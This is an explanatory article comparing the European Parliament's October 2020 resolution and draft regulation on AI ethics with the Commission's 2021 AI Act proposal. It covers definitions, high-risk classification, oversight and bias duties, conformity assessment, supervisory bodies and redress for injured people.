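# From Ibán García del Blanco's 2020 resolution to the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act

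## The three documents and Parliament's power to ask for a law

On 20 October 2020 the European Parliament adopted a resolution that asked the European Commission for a law on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI), robotics and related technologies. Parliament attached a full draft of the law it wanted, with definitions, articles and an annex. On 21 April 2021 the Commission published its own draft, the Artificial Intelligence Act, which became the European Union's general law on AI in 2024. Both drafts set binding requirements for a class of "high-risk" systems and limit the use of facial recognition in public places. They differ on who checks the systems and what an injured person can claim. It is hard to know how much of the overlap came from Parliament, because the Commission had already set out its plans in a White Paper (a policy paper that offers options for a law) in February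 2020.

Ibán García del Blanco, a Spanish Socialist who sat in the European Parliament from 2019 to 2024, drafted the resolution as rapporteur, the member who writes a report and steers it to a vote. He also coordinated his group, the Socialists and Democrats, on Parliament's special committee on AI until the committee's mandate ended in March 2022, according to *Ibán García Del Blanco*, a speaker profile from the Dutch music conference ESNS.

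### Why Parliament had to ask

With few exceptions, only the Commission, the EU's executive, can propose an EU law. Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council, where national governments sit, can amend a proposal and must both agree to the final text. But Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets Parliament ask the Commission for a proposal when it believes that carrying out the Treaties requires an EU law. The request needs a majority of all Parliament's members, not just of those who vote. The Commission may decline, but it must give its reasons. In an April 2016 agreement on law-making, it also committed to replying within three months.

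Ursula von der Leyen went further in July 2019, when she was seeking Parliament's votes to become Commission president. In her Political Guidelines, she promised to answer every request of this kind with a legislative act, on condition that it respected proportionality, the principles of better law-making, and subsidiarity, the rule that the EU acts only where member states cannot act well enough themselves. The commitment was political, and it left the Commission free to decide what the act would contain. In the same guidelines, she separately promised legislation on the human and ethical implications of AI within her first hundred days in office, so an AI law was on the Commission's agenda before García del Blanco began writing his report.

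Parliament made its formal request in paragraph 146 of the adopted text, P9_TA(2020)0275, published in Romanian as the European Parliament's *Cadrul de aspecte etice asociate cu inteligența artificială, robotica și tehnologiile conexe* (2020). It invoked Article 225 and asked for a regulation, the type of EU law that applies directly in every member state. It named Article 114 of the same treaty, which covers the internal market, as the legal basis. Parliament wanted the proposal to follow the detailed recommendations in the annex, leave existing sector-specific laws intact and fill only the gaps between them.

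The official labels for this kind of text can be confusing. *Artificial intelligence act*, a briefing on the later law, calls García del Blanco's resolution one of two "legislative resolutions" on AI; the other requested rules on civil liability. The Council of the European Union's *Resolutions and Decisions adopted by the European Parliament* (2020) lists it among the session's 18 "non-legislative acts". Both labels are fair, because Parliament was asking for legislation but its vote did not create any.

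### From the White Paper to the 2021 proposal

The Commission published the White Paper, COM(2020) 65, on 19 February 2020. One half dealt with research, investment and skills, and the other with a possible law. The Commission favoured concentrating binding duties on high-risk applications, meaning those where both the sector and the use were risky, with some exceptions. The duties would cover training data, record-keeping, information for users, accuracy and robustness, and human oversight, with special requirements for remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features. High-risk systems would undergo a conformity assessment, a check against the legal requirements, before they reached the market. Suppliers of other systems could join a voluntary labelling scheme, and national authorities would cooperate in a European structure.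 The Commission left out military AI, which the European Parliament regretted in paragraph 134 of its resolution.

A public consultation opened on the same day and closed on 14 June 2020, four months before Parliament's plenary vote. The European Commission received 1,215 replies, according to the explanatory memorandum to its later draft, *Harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021). Individuals sent 406 of them, companies and business associations 352, civil society organisations 160, academic and research institutions 152, and public authorities 73. Most respondents saw gaps in existing law or a need for new law.

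García del Blanco presented his draft report to the Legal Affairs Committee that spring. In its first paragraph, reproduced on Statewatch's *European Parliament* page, he called for AI always to respect "human agency and oversight" and to let people take back control at any time. Seven other committees gave opinions, and Parltrack, a website that follows parliamentary procedures, counts 1,489 amendments on the file. In September, Parliament's research service supplied a study, *European framework on ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (Evas, 2020), which argued that common EU action on AI ethics could strengthen the internal market and give the Union a strategic advantage.

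The committee approved the report on 1 October 2020 by 20 votes to none, with 4 abstentions. Parliament said in its press release on the vote, *Making Artificial Intelligence ethical, safe and innovative*, that a Commission proposal was expected in early 2021. On 14 October, six days before the full Parliament voted, the justice commissioner, Didier Reynders, confirmed at an online seminar that the Commission meant to legislate the following year. According to Agence Europe's *Parliament supports a mandatory liability regime for high-risk artificial intelligence systems*, he spoke of requiring a test or a presentation document before an AI product could go on sale, in line with the White Paper.

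García del Blanco could not attend the plenary debate on 19 October, so his colleague Marcos Ros Sempere presented the report. According to the verbatim record, the European Parliament's *Az ülések szó szerinti jegyzőkönyve* (2020), Ros Sempere described long negotiations between political groups that had started far apart and predicted that Parliament's position would be essential to the future European rules. The European Parliament's *Framework of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (2020) records that members adopted the resolution the next day by 559 votes to 44, with 88 abstentions. Article 225 required 353 votes in favour, a majority of Parliament's 705 seats.

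The adopted text, which is the authoritative version of what Parliament asked of the Commission, differs in places from the committee's version. Parltrack lists plenary votes on six amendments and separate votes on parts of Article 4 (the definition of "injury or harm") and Article 10 (social responsibility and gender equality). The adopted text's opening list of documents also includes the research service's study, which the committee's version does not cite.

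The White Paper came before the resolution, so the Commission cannot have taken the features it shares with the requested regulation from the resolution, although earlier debates in Parliament may have had some influence. In the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on a framework of ethical aspects* (2020), the committee itself described the law it wanted "as a follow up to the White Paper on Artificial Intelligence".

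Parliament borrowed from the Commission in smaller ways too. It adapted its definition of AI from a Commission communication of April 2018, according to a footnote to Article 4 of the requested regulation. Both institutions also drew on the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which an expert group appointed by the Commission published in April 2019. The guidelines set seven requirements: human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, fairness and non-discrimination, societal and environmental well-being, and accountability. The Commission built on them in the White Paper, and Parliament listed nearly the same requirements in paragraph 137 of its resolution. The requested regulation and the 2021 proposal both demand human oversight, but this more likely came from the guidelines than from either institution's reading of the other.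 Parliament's influence is easier to look for in points that are in both its draft and the 2021 proposal but not in the White Paper.

### The structure of the requested regulation

Parliament's draft has 55 recitals (the numbered reasons that precede the articles of an EU law), three chapters and an annex. Chapter I sets the scope and definitions, and its Article 5 requires all AI, whatever its risk, to respect EU law, human dignity, autonomy and safety. Chapter II applies only to high-risk technologies. Its articles cover human oversight, safety and transparency, non-discrimination, social responsibility, the environment, privacy and redress. They also provide for a risk assessment, a conformity assessment and a European certificate of ethical compliance, which a national authority would issue after a positive result. Chapter III requires each member state to appoint an independent supervisory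 authority and assigns coordination to the Commission or other EU bodies that might be designated for it. The annex lists the sectors and uses that count as high-risk.

### Developers, deployers, providers and users

The same word can refer to different people in different texts, so a comparison has to begin with vocabulary. In Article 4 of the requested regulation, the European Parliament defined a *developer* as any person or organisation whose decisions determine and control the course of a technology's development. *Deployment* covers running a technology and putting it on the market. A *deployer* is someone who takes part in deployment with a controlling or managing function, makes decisions, benefits from the result and exercises control over the risk. A *user* is anyone who uses the technology for purposes other than development or deployment.

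The Commission drew the lines elsewhere in Article 3 of its draft law, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). A *provider* develops an AI system, or has one developed, so that it can sell the system, give it away or start using it under its own name or brand. A *user* is any person or body that uses a system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. The Commission's "user" is therefore often Parliament's "deployer", and a private person, who is a user in Parliament's sense, falls outside the Commission's definition altogether. A recruitment tool shows the difference:

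| Who | White Paper | Requested regulation | 2021 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm that builds the tool and sells it | Developer | Developer, and also deployer if it controls how the tool is marketed | Provider |
| Employer that sorts applications with it | Deployer | Deployer if it manages the tool and controls the risk, otherwise user | User |
| Private person who tries it at home | Private user | User | Outside the definition of user |

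The Commission had itself used the terms "developer" and "deployer" in the White Paper, and it wanted each duty to fall on whoever was best placed to deal with the risk. It replaced these terms with "provider" and "user" in its 2021 proposal. Parliament and the Council restored "deployer" in the law they adopted in 2024, so "user" in the proposal corresponds to "deployer" in the present law.

### What the Commission wrote about the resolution

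In its explanatory memorandum, the Commission listed Parliament's October 2020 resolutions on ethics, liability and copyright, and singled out the one on ethics for specifically recommending legislation and including a draft regulation. The Commission then recalled von der Leyen's commitment on Article 225 requests and wrote that its proposal "takes into account" the ethics resolution while fully respecting proportionality, subsidiarity and better law-making, the same conditions von der Leyen had attached in 2019. In Recital 5 of the draft law, the Commission also wrote that the regulation ensures the protection of ethical principles, as Parliament had specifically requested.

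These passages show that the Commission treated its proposal as an answer to Parliament's request. They are weak evidence that Parliament influenced the content, because the Commission named no article that it had taken from Parliament's draft or changed because of it. Von der Leyen's commitment also gave the Commission a reason to present the proposal as a response, wherever the individual rules came from. Elsewhere in the memorandum, the Commission traced the proposal to her other 2019 promise, on AI legislation, and to the White Paper, whose aim of building trust in AI it said it was now carrying out.

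The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), which accompanied the proposal, compared five options, from a voluntary labelling scheme to mandatory requirements for every AI system. The Commission chose binding rules for high-risk systems and voluntary codes of conduct for the rest. The assessment did not treat Parliament's draft as a separate option.

Under the 2016 agreement, the Commission's reply would have been due by 20 January 2021. Parltrack lists the draft report, committee opinions, amendments, debate and final resolution among the procedure's documents, but no written answer from the Commission.

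## Which AI systems would be covered, and what would be required of them

The European Parliament and the Commission both reserved detailed duties for high-risk systems but treated other AI differently. Parliament wanted the general principles in Article 5 of its draft, such as respect for human dignity, to bind everyone who develops, deploys or uses AI. The Commission proposed no general principles. Its draft would ban a few practices, set disclosure rules for chatbots and some other systems, and leave the rest to existing law and voluntary codes of conduct.

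### What counts as AI

In the White Paper, the Commission left the legal definition of AI open and said only that it should be precise enough to give legal certainty and flexible enough to keep up with the technology. Parliament then defined AI by its behaviour. Article 4 of its draft describes a system, whether software or embedded in hardware, that "displays intelligent behaviour" by interpreting its environment and taking action, with some degree of autonomy, to achieve specific goals.

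Article 3 of the Commission's 2021 proposal defines an AI system as software that is built with a technique listed in Annex I and generates outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by humans. The annex lists machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based methods such as expert systems, and statistical and search methods. The proposal would have let the Commission update this list without a new law.

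A bank that scores loan applicants with a simple statistical formula would be using AI under the Commission's definition, because Annex I includes statistical approaches. Under Parliament's definition, the bank could argue that the formula has no autonomy, since Article 4 describes an autonomous system as one not limited to its pre-determined instructions. García del Blanco's first draft was closer to the Commission's later proposal. It covered software that finds patterns in data and draws conclusions from them, and it did not mention autonomy. Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat then drafting Parliament's parallel report on AI liability, proposed the words on intelligent behaviour and autonomy, according to Parltrack's *Activities of Axel VOSS related to 2020/2012(INL)*.

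Parliament's draft was broader in other respects. It also covered robotics, "related technologies" such as those that detect biometric or genetic data, and the data that any of these use or produce. It applied if any part of a technology was developed, deployed or used in the EU, so a company that built a system in Spain and sold it only in Brazil would have had to comply. The same company would have had no duties under the 2021 proposal, because a provider's obligations depended on the system being marketed or put into service in the EU, or on its output being used there.

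### Military systems

Parliament listed "defence and security" among its high-risk sectors and "autonomous military systems" among its high-risk uses. An army with an autonomous weapon would have had to keep it under human oversight and submit it to a national authority for assessment. In January 2021, Parliament again asked for common rules that included military AI, in a separate resolution that passed by 364 votes to 274, with 52 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence*.

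The Commission's proposal excluded AI systems developed or used exclusively for military purposes (Article 2). Recital 12 tied the exclusion to the EU's common foreign and security policy, for which the Treaties set separate procedures and national governments usually decide by unanimity. Those differences are a serious objection to Parliament's approach, because Parliament had based its draft on Article 114, an internal-market power. Since the exclusion applies only to exclusively military systems, an image-recognition system sold to both armies and border guards would still come under the proposal.

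### Three ways to define high risk

The White Paper's cumulative test required both a risky sector and a risky use. The Commission's examples of risky sectors were healthcare, transport, energy and parts of the public sector. A hospital's appointment-scheduling software would not normally count as high-risk, because a scheduling error seldom does serious harm even though healthcare is a risky sector. As exceptions to the test, recruitment and other uses that affect workers' rights would count as high-risk in any sector, as would remote biometric identification and other intrusive surveillance. The Commission suggested that some applications affecting consumers might be added.

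García del Blanco's original draft set a more open test, under which a technology in any sector was high-risk if it carried a significant risk of breaching the regulation's ethical principles. Agence Europe's *Idea of a European artificial intelligence agency is controversial in European Parliament* reported that members of the Legal Affairs Committee broadly welcomed a risk-based approach when they first discussed the draft in May 2020. Later that month Stéphane Séjourné, a French liberal, proposed that the test combine sector and manner of use, and that an annex contain an exhaustive list. His amendments are in Parltrack's *Activities of Stéphane SÉJOURNÉ related to 2020/2012(INL)*. Voss also wanted a test based on critical sectors and intended use.

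The committee agreed on an "exhaustive and cumulative" list of eight sectors and fourteen uses. A national authority would apply the list to each technology and also consider how severely the technology could harm society as well as individuals. Parliament therefore moved towards the White Paper during its own negotiations, but did not copy its exceptions.

By April 2021 the Commission had abandoned the cumulative test. Article 6 of its proposal offers two separate routes into the high-risk class:

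- **Product safety.** An AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or the safety component of a product, that existing EU law already requires an outside body to check before sale. The relevant laws cover machinery, toys and medical devices, among other goods.
- **Annex III.** A system is also high-risk if its intended purpose is on a list of uses in eight areas: biometric identification; critical infrastructure; education; employment; essential private and public services; law enforcement; migration and border control; and the administration of justice and democratic processes.

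Only the uses named under each heading would be covered. The Commission could add others later, but only within the eight areas. An employer that buys recruitment software would be covered whether it runs a hospital or a shoe shop, so recruitment, an exception in the White Paper, became an ordinary entry on the list.

The change did not always widen the law. Parliament's lists of high-risk sectors and uses included transport and automated driving, so they would have covered self-driving cars. The European Commission's *Propuesta de Reglamento del Parlamento Europeo y del Consejo* (2021), the Spanish version of the proposal, states in its explanatory memorandum that the proposal would not apply directly to AI in cars or aircraft, which have their own safety laws. Lawmakers would instead have to take the new requirements into account when they next adopted detailed rules under those laws.

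### Exams, insurance and election campaigns

Software that grades exams might have fallen outside the White Paper's test, because the Commission did not name education among its example sectors. It met both parts of Parliament's test, since Parliament listed education as a sector and the "grading and assessment of students" as a use. The Commission then included the assessment of students in Annex III. The same happened with loans. Parliament listed finance as a sector and the granting of loans as a use, and the Commission included credit scoring in Annex III, except for systems that small providers build for their own use.

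These two entries are among the better evidence that Parliament influenced the proposal, since the White Paper had neither, but they fall well short of proof. In August 2020, two months before Parliament's vote, the British government withdrew exam grades calculated by an algorithm after public protests, and officials in Brussels could have drawn their own conclusions. Automated credit decisions had already been a concern in data protection law for years.

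A tool that prices insurance was outside the White Paper's example sectors, although the Commission might have covered it through a consumer exception. Parliament's negotiators added finance and insurance to the list of sectors in September 2020, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament Committee on Legal Affairs says high-risk technologies based on artificial*, but they did not list insurance pricing as a use. The nearest entry reads "trading, brokering, taxation, etc.", and the "etc." is hard to reconcile with a list that is meant to be exhaustive. The Commission left insurance out of Annex III.

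On a strict reading, a flaw in Parliament's draft would exempt software that targets voters from the duties. The test is cumulative, so a system must match both a high-risk use and a high-risk sector in the annex. The annex lists "electoral processes and political campaigns" as a high-risk use, but none of the eight sectors fits that use. A political party does not belong to the public sector, which the annex describes as asylum, migration, border controls, the judiciary and social security.

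A court might reject the narrower reading because it would leave the entry on campaigns with no effect. Article 14 also supports the wider one, since it introduces sector, use and severity with the words "such as". But paragraph 14 of the resolution says explicitly that sector and use are cumulative criteria. Waste management has the same problem, because the negotiators removed the environment from the list of sectors but left waste management among the uses.

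The Commission did not fill the gap. The last heading in Annex III of its proposal mentions "democratic processes", but the only entry under it covers tools that help judges research and apply the law. Parliament and the Council added systems intended to influence voters and systems used to price life and health insurance in the law they adopted in 2024.

### Duties that became binding

The articles on the two sides correspond as follows. In the requested regulation, the duties apply to high-risk systems unless the table states otherwise.

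| Demand | Requested regulation | 2021 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight and the power to stop a system | Article 7 | Article 14, binding for high-risk systems |
| Data quality and bias | Article 9; Article 17 for data in all AI | Article 10, binding for high-risk systems |
| Accuracy and security | Article 8 | Article 15, binding for high-risk systems |
| Documentation | Article 8 | Articles 11 and 12, binding for high-risk systems |
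| Telling people they face an AI | Article 8 | Article 52, binding at any level of risk |
| Environmental impact | Article 11 | Article 69, voluntary |
| Gender equality | Article 10 | No duty |
| Workers' rights | Article 10 | No general duty, but many workplace systems are high-risk |
| Elections and disinformation | Article 10 | No duty, apart from disclosing deepfakes under Article 52 |

Parliament required "full human oversight at any time" and the ability to regain full control when needed, including by altering or halting the system. The Commission was more specific, requiring that the person overseeing the system be able to understand its limits, watch for the tendency to trust it too readily, override its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure. It required these abilities "as appropriate to the circumstances", which gives providers more discretion than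 Parliament's "full" and "at any time".

Parliament had already weakened this demand. García del Blanco's draft would have let people take back control of any AI "at any time". According to Parltrack, Voss proposed the words "when needed" and a limit to high-risk systems. The committee accepted both changes in substance, so the Commission was not responsible for either.

Parliament's resolution would have required the software, algorithms and data in high-risk systems to be "unbiased". They could not discriminate on grounds such as race, gender, education or criminal record, unless a legitimate aim made different treatment necessary and proportionate. The Commission's proposal regulated the data that go into a system rather than the result. Providers would have to examine their training, validation and testing data for possible biases and make sure that the data were relevant, representative,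 free of errors and complete. They could process sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnicity, where this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. An inspector can check a dataset more easily than whether a system is unbiased, but good data do not guarantee a fair outcome, and people who suffered discrimination would still have to rely on existing equality law. Parliament's Article 17 also asked developers and deployers of all AI to check outside data sources where feasible, a wider duty that the Commission did not take up.

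The two drafts have similar rules on accuracy and security. Both call for protection against attacks and a fallback if something goes wrong. Parliament wanted a system to indicate how likely it was to make mistakes, while the Commission wanted providers to state its accuracy in the instructions. Parliament also demanded that all operations be reproducible and that high-risk systems be "easily explainable". The Commission asked only for enough transparency to let the user interpret the output. "User" here means whoever runs the system, such as a school or employer, so the rule does not require an explanation for students or job applicants.

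The Commission's **documentation** requirements were far more detailed than Parliament's. Parliament wanted developers to document every phase to the highest applicable standards, so that an authority could assess compliance. The Commission specified the contents of a technical file, which would serve as evidence in the conformity assessment. It also required high-risk systems to record events automatically and added a risk-management process that would continue throughout a system's life.

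Parliament's articles limited the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI to high-risk systems, although a recital referred to informing citizens whenever a system uses AI. The Commission extended the duty to any system that interacts with people, unless it is obvious that they are dealing with an AI or the law authorises the system for detecting crime. It also required disclosure of deepfakes, with exceptions, and of systems that try to recognise emotions.

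The Commission also went further on banned practices, prohibiting social scoring by public authorities and certain manipulative systems likely to cause physical or psychological harm. Parliament had warned against manipulation in its resolution, but its draft law contained no list of prohibitions. Apart from the bans, the main duties in this section had already appeared in the White Paper, so they are poor evidence of Parliament's influence.

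### Environmental and social demands

The Commission weakened Parliament's most distinctive duties most. Article 11 of Parliament's text would have required a national authority to assess the environmental sustainability of every high-risk system and ensure that measures were in place to reduce and repair its effects, including energy use, waste and carbon emissions. The Commission moved environmental sustainability to Article 69 of its own proposal, which only encourages companies to write and follow voluntary codes. It moved accessibility for disabled people, public participation in design and the diversity of development teams to the same article.

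Under Article 10 of the committee's version, which dealt with society at large, high-risk systems must not interfere in elections, contribute to disinformation or widen the gender gap by preventing equal opportunities. They must also respect workers' rights and intellectual property, and promote good education and digital literacy. The Commission's proposal made none of this a general duty, and its Article 69 does not mention gender equality, workers' rights or disinformation by name. The proposal addresses some of these concerns elsewhere. Annex III includes software for recruitment, promotion, dismissal, allocating tasks and monitoring staff, so providers of these tools would have to meet the high-risk requirements. In paragraph 110 of the resolution, Parliament also wanted employers to tell applicants and workers in writing when they used AI in such decisions, but the proposal does not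 require this.

Parliament had also weakened its requirement on gender equality months before the Commission removed it. García del Blanco originally wanted all AI to be socially responsible and gender-balanced "in a manner that narrows the gender gap". Voss proposed deleting the paragraph. The committee kept a shorter version that applied only to high-risk systems and asked only that they not increase the gap.

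Article 10 would also have been difficult to enforce. An inspector can check whether a recruitment tool keeps logs, but would struggle to decide whether it promotes digital literacy, or what promoting digital literacy would mean for a tool that controls a power grid. This objection applies less to the environmental requirement, because companies can measure electricity use and estimate emissions.

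### Why the general principles disappeared

Voss also tried to remove low-risk AI from Parliament's draft entirely, but failed. The committee kept Article 5, which contained the principles for all AI. The article had some legal substance because it would have required private developers, deployers and users to respect the rights in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which is addressed mainly to public authorities. A national authority would have investigated suspected breaches. But Parliament gave little guidance on what respect for dignity or autonomy would require of, say, a spam filter.

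The Commission justified its narrower approach in the memorandum by saying that the proposal was limited to the minimum requirements needed to deal with the risks of AI, without unduly hindering technology or disproportionately raising the cost of bringing it to market. It estimated that compliance would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for a high-risk system worth €170,000, and that users would spend a further €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight where a system needed it.

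The cost figures in the Commission's impact assessment cannot show that Parliament's Article 5 would have been disproportionate, because the Commission did not estimate the cost of what Parliament had asked for. Parliament wanted general principles for all AI and detailed duties only where the risk was high. This was lighter than the broadest option the Commission rejected, which would have extended the detailed requirements to all AI at a correspondingly high cost.

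In June 2023 Parliament again tried to cover all AI, with an amendment requiring companies to make their best efforts to follow six general principles. The law adopted in 2024 mentions such principles only in a recital and again leaves most AI to voluntary codes. An amending regulation postponed the law's high-risk duties in July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* reports that they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in products.

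## Who would check AI systems, and what an injured person could do

Parliament wanted a public authority to check every high-risk system. The Commission left most of the checking to the companies that make the systems and expected public authorities to find and correct mistakes afterwards. Parliament's draft also included rules on complaints and redress, while the Commission relied on other laws for both.

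### Parliament's procedure

In the committee's version of the requested regulation, the European Parliament gave one national supervisory authority the whole task:

1. **Risk assessment (Article 14).** The authority decides whether a technology is high-risk, using the list of sectors and uses and the severity of the possible harm. Under Recital 13 it should consider any assessment that the developer or deployer has made, but it reaches its own conclusion.
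2. **Compliance assessment (Article 15).** The authority checks a high-risk technology against Articles 6 to 12, which include human oversight, bias, environmental impact and privacy.
3. **Certificate (Article 16).** If the result is positive, the authority issues a European certificate of ethical compliance.
4. **Monitoring (Article 15).** The authority continues to check the technology after the first assessment.

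The Commission, or another EU body, would write binding guidelines on how to carry out the compliance assessment, so that authorities in Finland and Malta would work in the same way. (The committee's version cites several of these articles by the wrong number, so the headings are the safer guide.)

Paragraph 13 of Parliament's resolution called for an advance ("ex-ante") risk assessment, but no article of the draft law forbids companies from selling a high-risk system without a certificate or requires them to tell the authority that a new system exists. The draft also sets no deadline for the authority's decision and no fines for companies that break the rules.

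Makers of other AI could apply for the same certificate voluntarily. The authority would still have to assess the system, but could check it against only some of the requirements. To make the certificate worth having, Parliament proposed in paragraph 136 that public bodies might buy high-risk AI only if it was certified, and in paragraph 119 it wanted schools and universities to aim for certified systems. Neither idea is in the articles of the draft law.

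The Commission's voluntary codes of conduct, by contrast, involved no outside check and no certificate. Companies could write and apply them themselves.

### The Commission's procedure

Under the 2021 proposal, a provider decides for itself whether its system is high-risk by comparing the system's intended purpose with Article 6 and Annex III. If the system is high-risk, the provider must set up a quality management system (Article 17), write the technical file and follow the assessment procedure in Article 43.

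For most uses in Annex III, this procedure is internal control. The provider checks that its quality management system meets the requirements, examines its own technical file, and confirms that its design process and monitoring plan match the file. It then signs a declaration of conformity (Article 48), applies the CE mark (Article 49) and registers the system in a public EU database (Articles 51 and 60). A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment, unless the provider planned for the change in the original file.

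The CE mark already appears on toys, electrical goods and many other products. A manufacturer that applies it declares that the product meets EU requirements and can then sell it throughout the single market. Parliament's certificate would have given buyers a public authority's finding rather than the manufacturer's own declaration.

Some systems needed a notified body, an independent testing organisation that a member state has approved:

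- **Products that already need an outside check.** If AI is a safety component of a medical device, for example, the body that checks the device would also check the AI against the new requirements.
- **Remote biometric identification.** The Commission's memorandum describes an outside check for all these systems, but Article 43 is less strict. A provider that had fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications could choose internal control instead.

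Systems in the other seven areas of Annex III did not need a notified body, although the Commission could require one later. The assessment of banks' credit-scoring systems would instead form part of existing banking supervision.

The European Commission gave its reasons in the memorandum that opens its *Laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021). It argued that AI was changing quickly, expertise in auditing it was only beginning to accumulate, and notified bodies would need time to build capacity. It also cited the public consultation, in which more than half of the respondents who gave a view on enforcement, especially business associations, favoured combining self-assessment before sale with official enforcement afterwards.

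Parliament's plan would have faced the same shortage of experts. The European Commission estimated that its lighter system would require 1 to 25 full-time staff in each member state, depending on the authorities already in place. A national authority that had to assess every high-risk system would presumably have needed many more. Parliament called for sufficient funding in paragraph 127 but did not estimate the cost.

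The shortage does not remove the conflict of interest. The European Consumer Organisation (BEUC), which represents national consumer groups, objected to self-assessment on the day the proposal came out. Its *EU proposal for artificial intelligence law is weak on consumer protection* (2021) described self-assessment as unsuitable for complex judgements that also concern people's rights and freedoms. A company can measure how often its system makes mistakes, but it also has to decide how large a difference between men's and women's results is acceptable, and a strict limit may delay the sale.

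The Commission relied on enforcement after systems were sold to discourage careless assessments. Providers would have to monitor their systems and report serious incidents, and authorities could demand documents, order corrections or take a system off the market. Under Article 71, fines could reach €30 million or 6 per cent of worldwide turnover for banned practices and breaches of the data requirements, and €20 million or 4 per cent for most other breaches. These powers were much more specific than anything in Parliament's draft.

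### A tool that ranks job applicants

Suppose a company in Lisbon develops software that ranks job applications, and a hotel chain in Vienna buys it. The software was trained on records of past hires, and it gives lower scores to applicants with gaps in their careers, many of whom are women who took time off to care for children.

Under Parliament's procedure, the tool matches both lists in the annex because employment is a high-risk sector and recruitment is a high-risk use. The Portuguese authority would also consider how severe the harm could be before classifying the tool as high-risk. It would then check whether the tool was biased or widened the gender gap, and might discover the problem with career gaps. If it did, the company would have to correct the tool to obtain its certificate. Otherwise, the authority could still find the problem through monitoring.

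Under the Commission's procedure, the company would see that Annex III lists recruitment software and classify its own tool as high-risk. Its staff would examine the training data for possible biases, complete the technical file and carry out the internal control assessment. The company would then apply the CE mark and register the tool. No authority would have to check the tool before the hotel chain began using it. The hotel chain would have to follow the instructions, keep the logs it controlled, monitor how the tool worked and tell the company if it saw a serious risk (Article 29).

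The tool then gives a low score to a woman who spent three years caring for her children, and the hotel chain rejects her. She may not know that software was involved, because neither draft law requires the written notice to applicants that Parliament wanted in its resolution. That notice would also have explained how to ask for a human review that could reverse the decision.

If she does find out, she could complain to the supervisory authority under Article 18 of Parliament's draft. The article makes the authority the first point of contact for suspected breaches, including discrimination, and requires it to assess the tool after such a complaint. The authority's findings could then support a claim under Article 13, which gives people the right to seek redress for harm from high-risk AI that breaches the rules. Article 4 expressly counts the loss of an employment opportunity as harm.

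She would still face the hardest part of the case. Article 13 does not specify which court would hear her claim, what she would have to prove, or whether the Portuguese developer or the Austrian employer would pay. Recital 28 refers to EU and national liability rules for the responsibility of each. In May 2020, Agence Europe reported that Axel Voss's draft of Parliament's companion proposal on liability concentrated on damage to life, health, physical integrity and property, so at first the proposal offered no obvious help to someone who had lost the chance of a job.

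The 2021 proposal gave her no complaints procedure and no right to redress. She could search the public database, but it would list providers' systems without showing which one the hotel chain had used. She could write to a market surveillance authority, because the general EU regulation on market surveillance requires these authorities to follow up complaints, but the proposal did not entitle her to an investigation of her case or to a reply.

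Her stronger options were in existing law. She could ask the hotel chain for her personal data and complain to a data protection authority. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also gives people a right to human intervention when an employer makes a significant decision by automated means alone, but this might not help if a manager had looked at the ranking before rejecting her. EU equality law would let her sue for indirect sex discrimination. If she could show facts that suggested discrimination, the employer would have to prove there had been none. Article 64 of the proposal would have helped indirectly by letting a public body that enforces equality law demand the provider's documentation and, if necessary, ask for a test of the tool.

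### A European agency or a board

García del Blanco's first draft called for a European Agency for Artificial Intelligence, which Parliament had already asked the Commission to consider in a 2017 resolution on robotics. Voss's amendments reproduce the passages he wanted to delete. According to Parltrack, the agency's main tasks were to supervise the application of the regulation, issue guidance, coordinate the national authorities, develop the ethical certificate and support exchanges with civil society. It would also outline criteria for the risk assessment, and one recital referred to it issuing certificates. The list did not include inspecting companies, fining them or overruling a national authority.

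Most political groups questioned the idea of a new agency when the Legal Affairs Committee discussed it on 12 May 2020. Agence Europe reported that they included the Christian Democrats, the liberals and two groups further to the right. García del Blanco was willing to reconsider, but he said the committee should give up the agency only if it would add nothing useful, not merely to save money. In an amendment dated 29 May, which Parltrack records, another member proposed that the idea of giving the task to a new or existing European body "should be assessed". The committee's final text used the same phrase and did not mention a new agency.

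The planned agency remained only in the explanatory statement, which the rapporteur signs and members do not vote on. In paragraph 128 of the resolution, the European Parliament asked the Commission to find the best way to organise coordination. It named three existing bodies as examples: the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA; the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU institutions' use of personal data; and the European Ombudsman. Article 20 kept much of the agency's planned work, such as guidance and consistent risk assessment, but did not specify who would do it.

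The Commission proposed a European Artificial Intelligence Board, chaired by the Commission and made up of national supervisory authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor (Article 57). The Board would advise, share good practice and issue opinions, but it could not bind a national authority. Parliament had wanted binding guidelines, at least on the method of assessment. The Board was closer to the cooperation structure in the White Paper, so it does little to show that Parliament influenced the proposal.

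Parliament required an "independent public authority" at national level. The Commission required each member state to choose one or more competent authorities and to safeguard their objectivity and impartiality (Article 59). Governments could give the work to existing regulators, which would save money and use their knowledge of particular industries. But a regulator that answers to a minister might find it harder to investigate a ministry's own AI system.

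The idea of an agency survived. Stahl, Rodrigues and colleagues (2022) consulted stakeholders, drew up terms of reference for an agency and contrasted it with the Board. The Commission later set up an AI Office within its own administration. In *From the AI Act to a European AI Agency*, Pavlidis asked whether the EU still needed a more robust agency.

### Redress, complaints and whistleblowers

Parliament's protections varied in strength. One appeared only in a recital, which can guide how a court interprets the law but cannot create a duty by itself.

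| Protection | Requested regulation | 2021 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Redress for harm | Article 13, for high-risk systems | No article |
| Complaints | Article 18, for any AI | No dedicated procedure |
| Whistleblowers | Articles 19 and 22 | No article |
| Fundamental rights assessments by public bodies | Recital 40 | No duty |

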